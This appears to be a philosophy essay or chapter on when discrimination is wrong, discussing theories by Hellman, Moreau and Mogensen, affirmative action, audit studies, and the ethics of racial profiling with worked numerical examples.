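The second row is weaker evidence of a wrong without harm than Helen's case, because judging harm by what would have happened otherwise can fail even when nobody discriminates. If two poisoners each put a fatal dose in a man's coffee, he would have died even if only one of them had done so, yet it would be odd to say that neither harmed him. So everyone needs a better account of harm, and on that account the manager may have harmed the woman after all. But a better account still wouldn't imply harm in the third version of Helen's case, where the applicants get everything they would have had and something they like more.

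### How much wrong is left?

If Helen or Cole acts wrongly, discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone. Slavny and Parr find Helen's act most clearly wrong when the applicants gain very little. They allow that the benefit might be large enough to defeat the wrong if she worked at a much lower-ranking university and got her applicants into Oxford. They don't say whether the benefit would outweigh the applicants' complaint or disable it.

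Suppose a colleague at that lower-ranking university finds out in time, but can stop Helen only by cancelling the Oxford places. Many people will think the colleague should let the offers go out and report Helen afterwards. The wrong to these applicants therefore seems light compared with the benefit to them. But a policy that wrongs some people and benefits others may be much harder to justify.

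## Does selecting by race or sex count against an act in every context?

Giving preference to minority applicants may help some people at the expense of others. Whether it wrongs anybody depends partly on whether selecting by race or sex counts against an act in every context. If it does, it counts against this policy too. If the setting affects how much it counts, or whether it counts at all, we have to look at the setting first.

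### The same trait in different settings

Each of these people sorts others by a trait:

- A landlord refuses Black tenants.
- A teacher seats blue-eyed pupils on the left of the room and brown-eyed pupils on the right.
- An office manager provides separate toilets for men and women, equally clean and equally close.
- A director making a film about Nelson Mandela auditions only Black actors.
- A man looking for a partner considers only other men.
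- A medical school prefers Black applicants to white applicants with slightly better marks.

Suppose that sorting people by an inborn trait always has a weight of 4 against an act, and that only the benefits vary. The seating plan would then be wrong, because it has no benefit over alphabetical order to outweigh the 4, but hardly anyone would accept that conclusion.

A defender of fixed weights could answer that only certain traits count, such as race and sex. But suppose the manager separates the toilets by race, and they are still equally clean and close. This seems plainly wrong, while most people see little or nothing wrong with separating them by sex. The wish for privacy doesn't fully explain the difference. White people in segregated towns often had a strong wish to avoid sharing toilets with Black people, and this did nothing to justify separate toilets.

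Perhaps selecting by race always counts against an act to the same degree, and the film's realism outweighs it. To test this, suppose the film were a radio play, so that realism was no longer a reason for the casting. Some people will now think that the white actors have a complaint. Others will still see none, because Black actors have long had fewer parts. Choosing a partner divides opinion in a similar way. Few people think that a gay man needs an excuse for turning women down. A white woman who will not consider Black men is also free to choose, but many people think her preference, unlike his, is open to criticism.

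Thomsen's definition of discrimination requires that someone is treated disadvantageously, but in the office with racially separate toilets, nobody has a worse toilet than anyone else. If the arrangement wrongs the Black staff, it must do so for some reason other than the quality of the toilets.

### Acts that demean

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman argues that it is wrong to sort people in a way that demeans them. According to the summary of her view in the paper *Discrimination at a Distance*, a person demeans someone if he fails to express respect for her equal moral worth and has more power than she does.

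An act's meaning depends on its social context, whatever the agent intends. Segregationists built separate toilets because they thought Black people unfit to share with white people, so a manager who revives the practice expresses that idea even if he only wants shorter queues. Separate toilets for men and women do not usually express anything similar. Eye colour has no such history, but sorting people by it can acquire a similar meaning. In 1968 Jane Elliott, a teacher in Iowa, told her class that children with one eye colour were better than the others and gave the favoured group privileges such as extra playtime. After that, sorting the same pupils by eye colour expressed the idea that one group was better.

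On Hellman's account, a person can demean others only if he has power over them. A penniless student who refuses to share a flat with white people because he thinks they are stupid expresses contempt for them, but he does not demean them if he has no power over them, although he may still be unjust.

In reply to Hellman and other critics, Moreau (2020), in *Discrimination, Subordination and Deliberative Freedom*, accepts that social meaning matters but denies that it fully explains why discrimination is wrong. Hellman suspects that stigma is what makes the lack of clean water in Indigenous communities discrimination. Moreau answers that Indigenous women also cannot fulfil their cultural role as keepers of the water, a loss that does not depend on any message about Indigenous people. She also points to neutral rules that demean nobody, such as the Canadian mounted police's former requirement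 that officers wear a Stetson hat, which a Sikh officer could not wear with a turban. Moreau thinks the problem is that those who wrote the rule were not thinking of Sikhs at all.

Another of Moreau's examples, a 2018 case before a human rights tribunal in British Columbia, is awkward for Hellman because the victims were white. The new owner of a resort repeatedly said he preferred to hire ethnically Chinese workers, because he believed they would not ask for overtime or holiday pay. He dismissed some white employees, and others resigned. As Moreau observes, his remarks were more insulting to the Chinese workers he hoped to hire than to the white workers he lost. If he wronged the white workers by selecting against them, he did not do so by marking them as inferior. Hellman could reply that the owner wanted to avoid paying wages he owed, which would be wrong whatever anyone's race. To isolate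 the racial element, we would need a case in which the owner pays properly and simply prefers Chinese staff.

### Moreau's three wrongs

In *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, a chapter of *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau argues that discrimination is wrong when it fails to treat people as the equals of others. It can do this in three ways:

- It can subordinate people, by helping to keep their group in a lower social position or by marking them out as inferior.
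- It can deny them a *deliberative freedom* to which they have a right. This is the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat a trait such as race as a cost, or to have it always before one's eyes.
- It can deny them a *basic good*, which is something a person needs in order to be, and be seen as, an equal in her society.

Moreau thinks that subordinating people, limiting their deliberative freedom and denying them a basic good are each enough to make discrimination wrongful, and she looks for cases that involve only one of these wrongs. A Toronto programme displayed sketches of supposedly typical passengers on public transport in a way that made riders from visible minorities invisible. Those riders lost no opportunity, but they were subordinated. The resort owner limited his white workers' deliberative freedom by making their race a disadvantage at work, but he did not lower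 the standing of white people in Canada. Wackenheim, who lost his living when French towns banned dwarf tossing, may have been denied a basic good without suffering either of the other wrongs.

Moreau doubts that any of these wrongs has a single weight in every case. She compares law schools that refused to admit women with schools that steered female students towards family law, and with schools where women must now dress alluringly for clerkship interviews. All of these practices subordinate women, but not equally. For the six examples, the two theories seem to have these implications:

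| Case | Does it demean anyone? | Does it involve any of Moreau's wrongs? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing Black tenants | Yes | Subordination and loss of deliberative freedom, perhaps also loss of a basic good |
| Seating by eye colour | No | No |
| Separate toilets for men and women | Usually not | Usually not, but a transgender employee who can safely use neither may lack a basic good |
| Auditioning only Black actors to play Mandela | No | Probably not |
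| Dating only men | No | No |
| Preferring Black medical applicants | Disputed | Disputed |

In *Moreau on Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) objects, among other things, that a bad pattern does not make every act within it wrong. Global warming is bad, but some people would defend his flight to a workshop in Toronto because it makes virtually no difference to the climate. One landlord's refusal to rent to a Black applicant may make just as little difference to the position of Black people. A few discriminatory acts may even improve that position. He imagines outrageous acts of racial discrimination in the last days of apartheid that helped to discredit the system.

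This objection has less force against Moreau because she does not treat subordination as the only wrong in discrimination. The rejected tenant has lost an opportunity because of his race, and he can complain of that even if rejecting him did not affect the wider pattern. She calls this a *personal wrong*, which gives him a claim to some remedy of his own, unlike a *group wrong*, which calls only for a change of practice.

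Lippert-Rasmussen also challenges the appeal to deliberative freedom. Suppose that every job pays women 10 per cent less than men, so that a female officer earns $90,000 instead of $100,000 and a female lawyer $180,000 instead of $200,000. This is wrong, but it does not change which job a woman should choose, since every option loses value in the same proportion. He therefore thinks it odd to say that the pay gap restricts her deliberations. Moreau replies that a woman who faces a penalty whatever she does can never forget that she is a woman. That is a real burden, but "deliberative freedom" seems a strained name for being free of it. Moreau could more easily say that the pay gap subordinates women.

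The drawback of this flexibility is that the list may be incomplete. Lippert-Rasmussen asks why it should not also include demeaning acts, or acts that spring from false beliefs about people's worth, and Moreau agrees that there may be wrongs beyond her three. So something may still count against the medical school's policy even though it involves none of the three.

### Affirmative action

Suppose the medical school adds marks to the scores of Black applicants, and as a result the last place goes to Maya, who is Black, instead of Tom, who is white. Many people think the school acts permissibly, but they may still disagree about whether Tom's complaint is outweighed, disabled or absent.

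Supporters of such policies usually accept limits on them, which is the best argument that the objection to selecting by race is outweighed rather than absent. They think the school should look for ways to admit more Black students that take less account of race, add no more marks than necessary, and stop when the gap closes. These limits make sense if the school is doing something regrettable to Tom. American constitutional law had a similar structure. Courts treated every racial classification as suspect, and a university had to show that it served a compelling interest by narrowly drawn means. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina failed this test.

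Moreau's chapter locates the wrong in what a quota for women or minorities does to the people it helps. It invites others to think they could not have succeeded on merit, and they have to work among colleagues who see them as "charity cases". For a time this reinforces their subordination and limits their deliberative freedom. But leaving the inequality alone also wrongs them. Moreau suggests that in such cases we wrong people whatever we do, although one choice may still be right all things considered. She thinks it helps to justify the quota that these burdens fall on members of the group it benefits. Tom is not in that group, so her argument gives Maya a complaint but doesn't settle whether he has one.

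Tom's complaint might instead be disabled because race should not affect people's chances and had already affected Maya's. If segregated housing and poor schools lowered her score, the added marks cancel an effect of race. Suppose officials made some runners start ten metres behind the others because of their race. If the officials then move those runners forward, a runner who started ahead can't object, although he could normally object to different starting lines. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, similarly hold that treating people the same after others have treated them unequally is not race-neutral, because it takes a stand on what equality requires.

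This explanation depends on facts about the individuals. If Maya is a surgeon's daughter from a rich suburb and Tom went to a failing school, the marks may not be offsetting any disadvantage she has relative to him. The same reasoning might favour adding marks for bad schooling, whatever the applicant's colour.

Those who think that Tom never had a complaint can say that the best-qualified applicant has no right to a medical school place, as Arneson says of jobs. A school might prefer applicants from remote districts because they are more likely to return there as doctors, and a city applicant who lost out would be disappointed but not wronged. In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a similar view, that a rejected white applicant had a right to have his interests count equally when the school chose its policy, but no right to a policy that ignored race. On Hellman's account,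 too, nothing counts against the school's choice unless it demeans Tom, and a preference meant to undo the exclusion of Black people does not express the idea that white people matter less.

The three diagnoses agree about the original case but diverge when we change it:

| Version of the policy | If the complaint is outweighed | If past injustice disables it | If it was never there |
|---|---|---|---|
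| It works, in an unequal society | Permissible, but Tom has a complaint | Permissible, no complaint | Permissible, no complaint |
| It achieves nothing, in an unequal society | Wrongs Tom | Wasteful, but doesn't wrong him by selecting by race | Wasteful, but doesn't wrong him by selecting by race |
| It achieves nothing, in a society that never had racial inequality | Wrongs Tom | Wrongs Tom | Doesn't wrong him by selecting by race |

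In the second version, many people will feel that Tom has lost his place for nothing. They would feel the same about a city applicant who lost a place to an equally useless preference for applicants from remote districts, so we should compare the two. If Tom's complaint seems stronger, selecting by race adds to the complaint even in an unequal society, which favours the view that it is outweighed in the original case. If the complaints seem equal, that is some evidence for the other diagnoses, though a single pair of cases cannot settle the matter.

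Researchers could find out whether preferences narrow the gap in the long run and whether colleagues think less of the people who benefit from them. This evidence would show how strong the case for the policy is and whether Moreau is right about the burden it places on people like Maya. It could not show whether Tom's complaint is disabled or never existed.

### When the aim is to protect

People sometimes select by sex or race to benefit those they single out. Such cases also let us test whether a wrong remains when the usual harms are missing. Suppose that each year 6 in every 1,000 women who walk home from a factory's late shift are attacked, and 2 in every 1,000 men. The firm offers everyone a minibus, but few people use it. The firm then makes the minibus compulsory for women but not for men, and the women's risk falls to 2 in 1,000.

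Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, argue that a paternalistic rule that restricts women but not men is pro tanto wrong even if it makes women better off, because it disrespects them by denying them an authority over their own good that it leaves to men. They point out that, on the harm account, a policy's effects on the people it restricts cannot make it wrongful discrimination if the policy benefits them.

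Comparing two versions of the minibus rule supports them. If the firm made the minibus compulsory for everyone, a woman could object to being treated like a child. Under the actual rule, which applies only to women, she can also object that the firm trusts her male colleagues to decide for themselves. This seems to be a further complaint, and it comes from the selection by sex. Moreau notices something similar in the ban on dwarf tossing, which patronisingly suggests that people with dwarfism, like children, need protection from activities they have agreed to.

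Women in this case lose a choice that men keep, so a defender of the harm account could treat control over one's own journey as part of well-being. To remove this loss, we can consider a woman who would have taken the minibus anyway. Midtgaard and Pedersen's explanation still applies to her, because the firm has denied her the same authority. She still seems to have a complaint, though a slight one.

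However, the complaint depends on the trait used to select people. If the firm made the minibus compulsory for its 16-year-old apprentices and let the adults walk, it would be selecting by age for the apprentices' own good, and few people would call that disrespectful. Sixteen-year-olds have less authority over such decisions than adults, whereas women have no less than men.

Midtgaard and Pedersen don't think that paternalistic discrimination is always wrong all things considered. Where social conditions put one group at greater risk, a government or employer may have to choose between protecting people equally and equally respecting their authority over their own lives. The factory's rule gives men and women the same risk, but lets only men choose whether to take it. Without the rule, women may choose too, but they suffer three times as many attacks. Better street lighting or more police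 might make this trade-off unnecessary, but until then the firm's reason to protect women might outweigh the disrespect. Men might also have a grievance, since 2 in 1,000 of them are still attacked, and Midtgaard and Pedersen argue that such policies can sometimes show a lack of respect for the worth of the people they leave out.

### Can race vary on its own?

All these comparisons assume that we can change one trait without changing anything else. Courts often assume this too. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), adopts a US court's test for job discrimination, which is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

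Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this test rests on a mistaken view of what race is. She starts from the widely held view that race is a social construction. Slavery, segregation and immigration law turned certain physical features into markers of social position, and those markers now affect how people interpret everything else about a person. If so, there is no neutral applicant to whom we could add one race or another.

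Her example is a high-school diploma. A researcher who wants two equally educated applicants, one Black and one white, can give each a diploma. But many American cities have long had worse schools in Black neighbourhoods, so an employer may read the same diploma differently. If the researcher names a well-known, mostly white school for the Black applicant, the employer may wonder how he got in.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of two people under arrest, one Black and one white, with no prior arrests. A prosecutor who believes that Black people run a higher risk of arrest may find the Black suspect's clean record surprisingly good and the white suspect's merely normal. If the police arrested both in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may wonder what the white suspect was doing there. In each case, matching the two people in one respect makes them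 different in another.

Kohler-Hausmann concludes that calling an act discriminatory is already a moral judgment. She writes in the abstract that a theory of discrimination needs both an account of the meanings and practices that make up a category such as race and a moral theory of what is fair given what that category is. Her view conflicts with Thomsen's definition, which contains no moral terms.

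#### Audit studies

Social scientists have a practical answer in the *audit study*, where they send employers people or applications that are alike except for a sign of race and record the responses. In one of the largest, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fake applications for 11,000 entry-level jobs at large American companies (Michigan Public, 2024). They assigned distinctively Black or white names at random, so any consistent difference in the replies should come from the names.

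J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* reports a contact rate of 25.1 per cent for applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent for those with Black names. The typical company called applicants with white names about 9 per cent more often, and the companies that discriminated most called them about 24 per cent more often. Just 23 companies accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the gap. An experiment in Boston and Chicago, published twenty years earlier, had found a difference of 50 per cent.

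Defenders of the method can say that it needs to change only what an employer believes about an applicant's race, because that belief is what matters for discrimination. Singh and Wodak (2023), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, compare two employers who each reject an applicant, one Black and one white, because he has the stereotypically Black name Jamal. They argue that the employer's perception explains both rejections, and that the white Jamal has been seriously wronged too. A researcher can vary an employer's perception by changing one line of an application.

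Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reply that the 2.1 points do not measure a reaction to race alone, because studies have found that stereotypically Black names also prompt beliefs about a person's income and criminal record. But if an employer thinks that Jamal is poor *because* he thinks that Jamal is Black, race still explains the rejection, and Thomsen's third condition is met. The reply is stronger where a name suggests poverty directly, as some white names do. Researchers can check for this effect by using several names for each race and comparing those that suggest similar backgrounds.

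The two sides are closer than this suggests. Kohler-Hausmann says that she is not attacking audit studies. She thinks they provide evidence of discrimination because most of us already believe that people with these credentials ought to get the same response, whatever their race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept the conclusions of much of this work, including an earlier paper by Kline and his colleagues. But they reject the claim that the method alone can settle whether the treatment is wrong. They seem right, since a gap in calls between applicants with and without a driving licence would be just as easy to measure, and nobody would be troubled by it.

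#### Which pairs survive

Many of the pairs of cases that philosophers compare do not change anyone's race. Cole and Dunn each turned away a Black applicant, but for different reasons. The two firms with a minibus differ in whom their rule covers. Kohler-Hausmann's argument does not undermine such comparisons, although we still need to know what race means in a society to understand why Cole's reason is bad.

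Comparing two cases that differ only in the race of the person mistreated can miss racism. *Discrimination at a Distance* discusses a white basketball coach whose employer dismisses him for being married to a Black woman. If the coach were also Black, a racist employer might well dismiss him anyway, so changing only his race would not reveal the racism. The employer is hostile towards Black people and dismisses the coach for his connection to one.

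Her argument is a stronger objection to comparisons that reverse the races. Opponents of affirmative action often ask whether we would accept a medical school that added marks for white applicants, and infer that the actual policy must be just as bad. But a preference for white applicants would extend a long history of exclusion, while a preference for Black applicants works against one. The policies differ in much more than the race of the people they favour, so we can condemn one without condemning the other. Tom may still have a complaint, but this comparison can't show that he does.

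The same difficulty affects the example of a society that had never known racial inequality, which was supposed to separate a disabled complaint from one that never existed. If hierarchy is part of what makes a group a race, the people in that society would have different skin colours but not different races. Preferring one colour might then be no more troubling than seating pupils by eye colour. The example would do little to help us decide whether the history of the actual United States disables Tom's complaint, because without a history of that kind there would be no selection *by race* for him to complain about.

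## Is racial profiling a wrong that can be outweighed?

Police engage in racial profiling when they use race as evidence in deciding whom to stop or search. Mogensen, in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, defines it as giving members of a racial group extra scrutiny because officers expect the group to be overrepresented among people who commit some type of crime. Race need not be the officers' only ground for suspicion. Unlike affirmative action, which favours members of a group with a history of exclusion, racial profiling adds to the burdens of such a group. Its defenders appeal to crime statistics.

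Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist, drove to work in New Jersey in a gold BMW. State troopers stopped him more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000 and asked whether he had drugs or weapons in the car. By his account, he never got a ticket.

Actual profiling often involves prejudice, abuse and unreliable figures, which nobody in the philosophical debate defends. Philosophers usually debate what Lippert-Rasmussen calls *unalloyed* profiling, in which the statistics are accurate, the officers are unprejudiced and well behaved, the laws they enforce are just, and the profiling reduces crime, though the surrounding society may still be racist. If unalloyed profiling is wrong in some respect, better training and data won't remove the objection.

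### What the statistics have to show

Risse and Zeckhauser argue in *Racial Profiling* (2004) that racial profiling by police can be morally permissible even in a society with serious racism. They assume that members of some racial groups are more likely to commit certain crimes, and that stopping them more often prevents more crime than anything else the police could do with the same money and the same disruption.

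The second assumption doesn't follow from the first. An officer may learn nothing from a driver's race that he couldn't learn from the time, the place and the driver's behaviour. Risse and Zeckhauser also mention a 2003 newspaper report that police in Massachusetts were far more likely to search the cars of Black and Hispanic drivers than those of white drivers, but that white drivers more often faced drug charges after a search. If that was because more white drivers had drugs, an accurate profile would have targeted white drivers. Arrest figures are a poor check on a profile's accuracy, because police who search one group more often will also catch more of its offenders.

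The rest of this section takes both assumptions as given. Risse and Zeckhauser still think that using race needs a justification. Stopping people *only* because of their race would be absurd and unjust, but they cite Kagan's account of the additive fallacy to argue that it does not follow that race is an equally bad reason when it is one item in a longer profile. Its moral significance may depend on what accompanies it.

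### How much harm do the stops add?

The legal scholar Randall Kennedy argues that profiling fails even a cost-benefit test once we count the resentment, hurt and loss of trust in the police that it causes. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that these harms matter but attribute most of them to background racism. They call a harm *expressive* if it occurs mainly because of harms attached to other practices. Suppose a badly run department store takes forty-five minutes to process every credit application. A white customer sees incompetence, while a Black customer may reasonably suspect that she is waiting because of her race. The wait hurts her more because of how people have treated her elsewhere.

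They support their claim with two thought experiments. First, they conjecture that profiling would cause no resentment in a society without racism. Second, they say that Black Americans would be better off, but "only slightly so", if a court banned profiling in the actual United States and everything else stayed the same.

Some invented numbers for the total harm to Black people show what each experiment can establish:

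| | No profiling | Profiling |
|---|---|---|
| No racism | 0 | 2 |
| Racism | 90 | 100 |

The first experiment concerns the top row, where profiling adds only 2. That small effect doesn't justify profiling in a racist society, where the bottom row applies and profiling adds 10. Risse and Zeckhauser agree that we should take existing racism as given, so their case depends on the second experiment. They admit that they have no conclusive evidence for its result.

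Even if the result is right, it may not show much. In a footnote, Risse and Zeckhauser suggest that the harms of profiling and of other forms of racism may be *subadditive*, meaning that together they do less damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose five practices humiliate the same people, and any four do nearly as much damage as all five. Ending any one of them would then help only slightly. Risse and Zeckhauser reply that profiling, unlike most racist practices, does some good. That is a reason to treat it differently, but it doesn't make the small figure a fair measure of profiling's share of the damage.

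Lever objects, in a 2005 article and again in a response to Risse (2007), that profiling helps to produce the racism that Risse and Zeckhauser treat as background. She argues that it encourages people to think of crime as Black, and probably discourages Black people from living, working or travelling in white neighbourhoods and from joining the police. It also sends officers into more encounters expecting danger, which makes it more likely that somebody gets hurt. If she is right, the second experiment is misleading, because a ban on profiling would not leave everything else the same.

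Risse and Zeckhauser's other evidence is that white people did not object when police hunting a sniper around Washington in 2002 looked for a white man. Risse takes this to show that people mind being profiled only if society already looks down on their group. Lever thinks he asks the wrong question, because white people may not mind being classified as white but might well mind belonging to a group that the police consider especially prone to crime.

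Lever's last objection concerns how much weight to give whatever harm profiling does. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, a hospital short of sterile gloves should give special consideration to patients with weak immune systems, because a minor infection could kill them. Similarly, Lever argues, an extra burden on people who already suffer from racism is harder for them to bear and harder for others to justify. She concludes that profiling can't be a normal part of police work, though it might be allowable in exceptional circumstances. According to Lever, Risse has conceded that he and Zeckhauser may have underestimated the harm.

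### A worked example

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 drivers, 20,000 belong to group A and 80,000 to group B. Two per cent of drivers in group A and 1 per cent in group B have illegal guns in their cars, so the base rate for the whole city is 1.2 per cent. The police can search 1,000 cars a month, and can choose them either at random or only from group A.

Suppose a search imposes 1 unit of burden on an innocent driver through delay and embarrassment. If police choose group A because of its race, the burden might still be 1, as Risse and Zeckhauser's view suggests, or 3, because each search also adds to resentment and distrust.

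| | Random searches | Group A only, burden of 1 | Group A only, burden of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns found | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Searches per gun | 83 | 50 | 50 |
| Innocent people searched | 988 | 980 | 980 |
| Innocent people searched from group A | 196 | 980 | 980 |
| Total burden on innocent people | 988 | 980 | 2,940 |
| Value per gun at which the benefit equals the burden | 82 | 49 | 147 |

If the burden is 1, profiling is better than random searching in every respect except how it distributes the searches. It finds more guns and searches slightly fewer innocent people. If the burden is 3, finding a gun must be worth more than 147 units for profiling to do more good than harm. For profiling to do more good than random searching, finding a gun must be worth more than 244 units, because the 8 extra guns have to make up for 1,952 extra units of burden. The dispute between Kennedy and his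 critics is largely about the size of the burden, which the accuracy of the crime figures doesn't settle.

Even with accurate figures, 98 per cent of the group A drivers whom police search have done nothing wrong. The success rate of real searches is often no higher. Thomsen (2011), in *We Will Find the Black Man Who Did This*, reports that Danish police carried out 17,977 searches over 14 months and found 300 weapons, or about one for every 60 searches. In Amsterdam, 32,332 searches produced 702 weapons, of which 15 were firearms.

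Thomsen uses a similar calculation that also counts police time, punishment, deterrence and the crimes that offenders can't commit in prison. He concludes that the benefits of profiling are unlikely to outweigh its drawbacks, because the drawbacks are fairly certain and the benefits are not. Deterrence is hard to estimate, and profiling may encourage some crimes as well as deter others. Risse and Zeckhauser point out that if police search only the group most likely to offend, everyone else gets a "free crime", so they recommend searching some people from every group. In the example, if only eight of the 80,000 drivers in group B started carrying guns because nobody searched them, that would cancel out the extra guns that profiling finds in a month.

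### Who bears the burden?

The total burden is the same whether police search 980 innocent drivers once or 98 of them ten times. Randolph would see a difference, and so would the rest of group A, whose innocent members face five times as many searches under profiling as under random selection.

Risse and Zeckhauser answer that societies often share the costs of a public good unequally. People who live near an airport put up with the noise, and in wartime the draft may take only young men. In a society where such burdens even out and people accept the system, nobody has a reasonable complaint. They don't think we live in that society, so they require that the group carrying the extra burden gain more than it loses, or that people whom police search and don't arrest receive compensation.

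They think Black Americans may well meet this condition, because most victims of crimes by Black people are Black. Lever replies that police who cared about these victims would concentrate on protecting them, and that profiling often aims to make white neighbourhoods feel safe. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that many Black Americans have good reason to reject the bargain, and that imposing it for their own good would be paternalistic. They want the communities concerned to endorse it democratically first. They also admit that the bargain may offer Randolph nothing. They think police could justify stopping him only if the need to reduce crime were especially urgent, in which case he would be unlucky but not treated unfairly.

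That conclusion is hard to accept. Other people's urgent need may explain why Randolph should put up with the stops, but he has still given up more than they have for a benefit that goes to them. It seems more natural to say that the need outweighs his complaint, and that the state owes him at least an acknowledgement and perhaps the compensation that Risse and Zeckhauser mention.

### An injustice to each person

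Mogensen thinks that arguments about harm can't explain why people object to profiling so strongly. Resentment, stigma and insult mostly depend on people knowing that police use race, yet many opponents would also condemn profiling that police kept secret. Eidelson, by contrast, accepts that if secret profiling were entirely harmless, there might be no substantial objection to it.

Mogensen instead proposes that it is pro tanto wrong to treat one person worse than another if:

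1. the reason involves a judgement about what she merits or deserves, and that judgement relies on some trait of hers;
2. there is sufficient reason to believe that she isn't responsible for having the trait;
3. there is sufficient reason to believe that she isn't responsible for the fact that others use the trait as a basis for treating her in this way.

Profiling meets all three conditions, whether or not anyone finds out. Choosing a Black actress for a Black role doesn't meet the first condition, because the director isn't judging the white actresses' talent by their race. Mogensen also thinks it is permissible for police to look for a South Asian man after a victim describes a South Asian mugger. If the man they detain is the mugger, he is responsible for the description, so the third condition fails.

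This works well if the police have one suspect. In a large city, though, the description may fit 5,000 men, and the police then have excellent reason to believe that any particular one of them is not the mugger and so is not responsible for the description. The third condition seems to hold after all. Thomsen doubts that the two practices differ in kind, since a witness's description and a crime statistic both help police estimate how likely a particular person is to be an offender. Searching for a described suspect may therefore also be a slight wrong, which the need to catch the mugger easily outweighs.

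Mogensen could accept this, because he regards the unfairness in his principle as minor. He thinks men suffer it when they pay more than women for car insurance, and white men suffer it when police stop them while looking for a serial killer. His second principle explains why profiling Black Americans is much worse. On this principle, there is more reason against an act if it belongs to a pattern of similar acts that together produce something very bad. He takes an example from Derek Parfit, in which each of many torturers turns a dial so slightly that the victim feels no difference, although the combined effect is agony. Each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together.

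For Black Americans, the pattern is racial oppression, the many injustices that people suffer because they belong to that group. Previous injustice thus intensifies a wrong that would otherwise be small. This also answers Risse and Zeckhauser's point about increments, because one practice, or one stop, may add very little to the harm of racism and still be a serious wrong as part of that pattern. Mogensen concedes that philosophers dispute the principle, since some deny that many acts can do harm together if none of them does any alone.

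### Three searches at a checkpoint

To test whether past injustice matters, we can keep the search the same and change the history of the trait. The hunt for the Washington sniper is a poor comparison, because the police were looking for someone who had already killed several people and the search was soon over. (The profile was also wrong. The killers were two Black men, who may have passed through police roadblocks.)

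Suppose instead that an officer at a checkpoint searches cars for guns. A computer tells him which drivers to choose and never gives a reason, so nobody else learns what the profile is. In each version, 2 per cent of the drivers it selects have a gun, compared with 1 per cent of other drivers:

- The computer selects drivers born in March. Nobody has ever treated people badly for this.
- It selects drivers born in a valley where a flood destroyed the farms. Many of them grew up poor, and some turned to crime. The flood was nobody's fault, and the government did all it could to help.
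- It selects Black drivers, many of whom grew up poor because officials had segregated their parents' neighbourhoods and starved them of money.

Mogensen's account implies that the first two searches are slightly unfair and the third is much worse. Most people will probably agree about the drivers born in March, who can complain of little more than bad luck. The drivers from the valley are a harder case. Searching them seems worse than searching people born in March, because they have had enough trouble already. No earlier injustice can explain this difference, but a view that gives more weight to losses suffered by badly off people can explain it.

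The search of the Black drivers seems worse again, although the two groups are equally poor. One explanation is that officials helped make these drivers poor, and officials now use the results as evidence against them. So disadvantage and injustice may both strengthen the complaint. Someone who explains the complaint by disadvantage alone could reply that we can't help thinking of the other burdens Black drivers face. To answer this, we would have to imagine that the valley's people suffer just as much from causes that are nobody's fault, which is difficult to do clearly.

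Hosein (2018) also makes history decisive. He argues that it is impermissible to profile African Americans or Muslims even if it reduces crime, while profiling white men may be permissible. Mogensen, by contrast, is open to the possibility that the benefits would outweigh the injustice in some possible world.

### When adding up is the wrong method

If Mogensen is right, we could try to include the injustice in the worked example by raising the burden of each search to, say, 10. Profiling would then be better than random searches only if finding a gun were worth more than about 1,100 units. But on many views of rights, no amount of benefit to other people can cancel an injustice to one person.

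Risse and Zeckhauser accept this for *pejorative* discrimination, which includes differential treatment that has the aim or effect of maintaining an oppressive relationship between groups. They say the state's duty not to discriminate in this way limits how it may pursue security and should not be balanced against it. They avoid the conclusion that profiling violates this duty by denying that using race adds to oppression. In their view, any burden that isn't merely expressive is only an inconvenience.

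This makes Risse and Zeckhauser's argument easier to defeat than the cost-benefit calculation suggests. The calculation treats a small contribution to racism as a small harm, but under their definition even a small contribution might make profiling pejorative discrimination, and then the number of guns it finds would no longer justify it. If Lever is right that profiling keeps Black people out of some neighbourhoods and out of the police, it violates a right on their own terms.

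Another possibility is that race is what Gardner calls an excluded reason, one that police may not act on however strong it is. The statistics could still be accurate evidence, just as an illegally obtained confession may be true. Kennedy takes a similar view when he says that officials should judge people by their own conduct and not even partly by racial generalisations. In the worked example, police who followed this rule would need 1,667 random searches to find 20 guns, and would search 1,647 innocent people instead of the 980 searched under profiling. Everyone would share the extra searches. Risse and Zeckhauser think the money for those searches would do more for Black Americans if the state spent it on reducing racism, but that is true only if the state would spend it that way.

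An exclusion need not cover every emergency. Risse and Zeckhauser imagine that terrorists have hidden a nuclear bomb in upper Manhattan and that the police know the terrorists' ethnicity. Few people would want the police to ignore that information. But someone who makes an exception for the bomb can still refuse to make one for the guns at the checkpoint.

### What the polls can show

Mogensen starts from a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67 per cent of Americans said that police are never justified in using race to decide which motorists to stop. Carlson's *Racial Profiling Seen as Pervasive, Unjust* reports that, in the same poll, 31 per cent thought profiling was justified for motorists, 25 per cent for shoppers and 45 per cent for airline passengers.

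More recent surveys also find that most Americans oppose racial profiling. In Verasight's *More than three-quarters oppose police using race to decide who to stop* (2026), 78 per cent of 1,000 adults disagreed that police should be allowed to use race and ethnicity in choosing whom to stop, and 10 per cent agreed. *How Americans See Immigration Officers’ Behaviors and Civilian Actions* (Daniller and Oliphant 2026) reports that 72 per cent think it unacceptable for immigration officers to check someone's immigration status because of their appearance or language. Among Republicans, 51 per cent called it unacceptable and 48 per cent acceptable.

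None of these questions specified that the statistics were accurate or that the stops reduced crime. The Cato Institute came closer by asking about officers who stop members of certain groups because they *believe* those groups commit more of certain crimes. It found that 63 per cent opposed the practice and 37 per cent favoured it. But respondents may have been thinking of officers whose beliefs are false.

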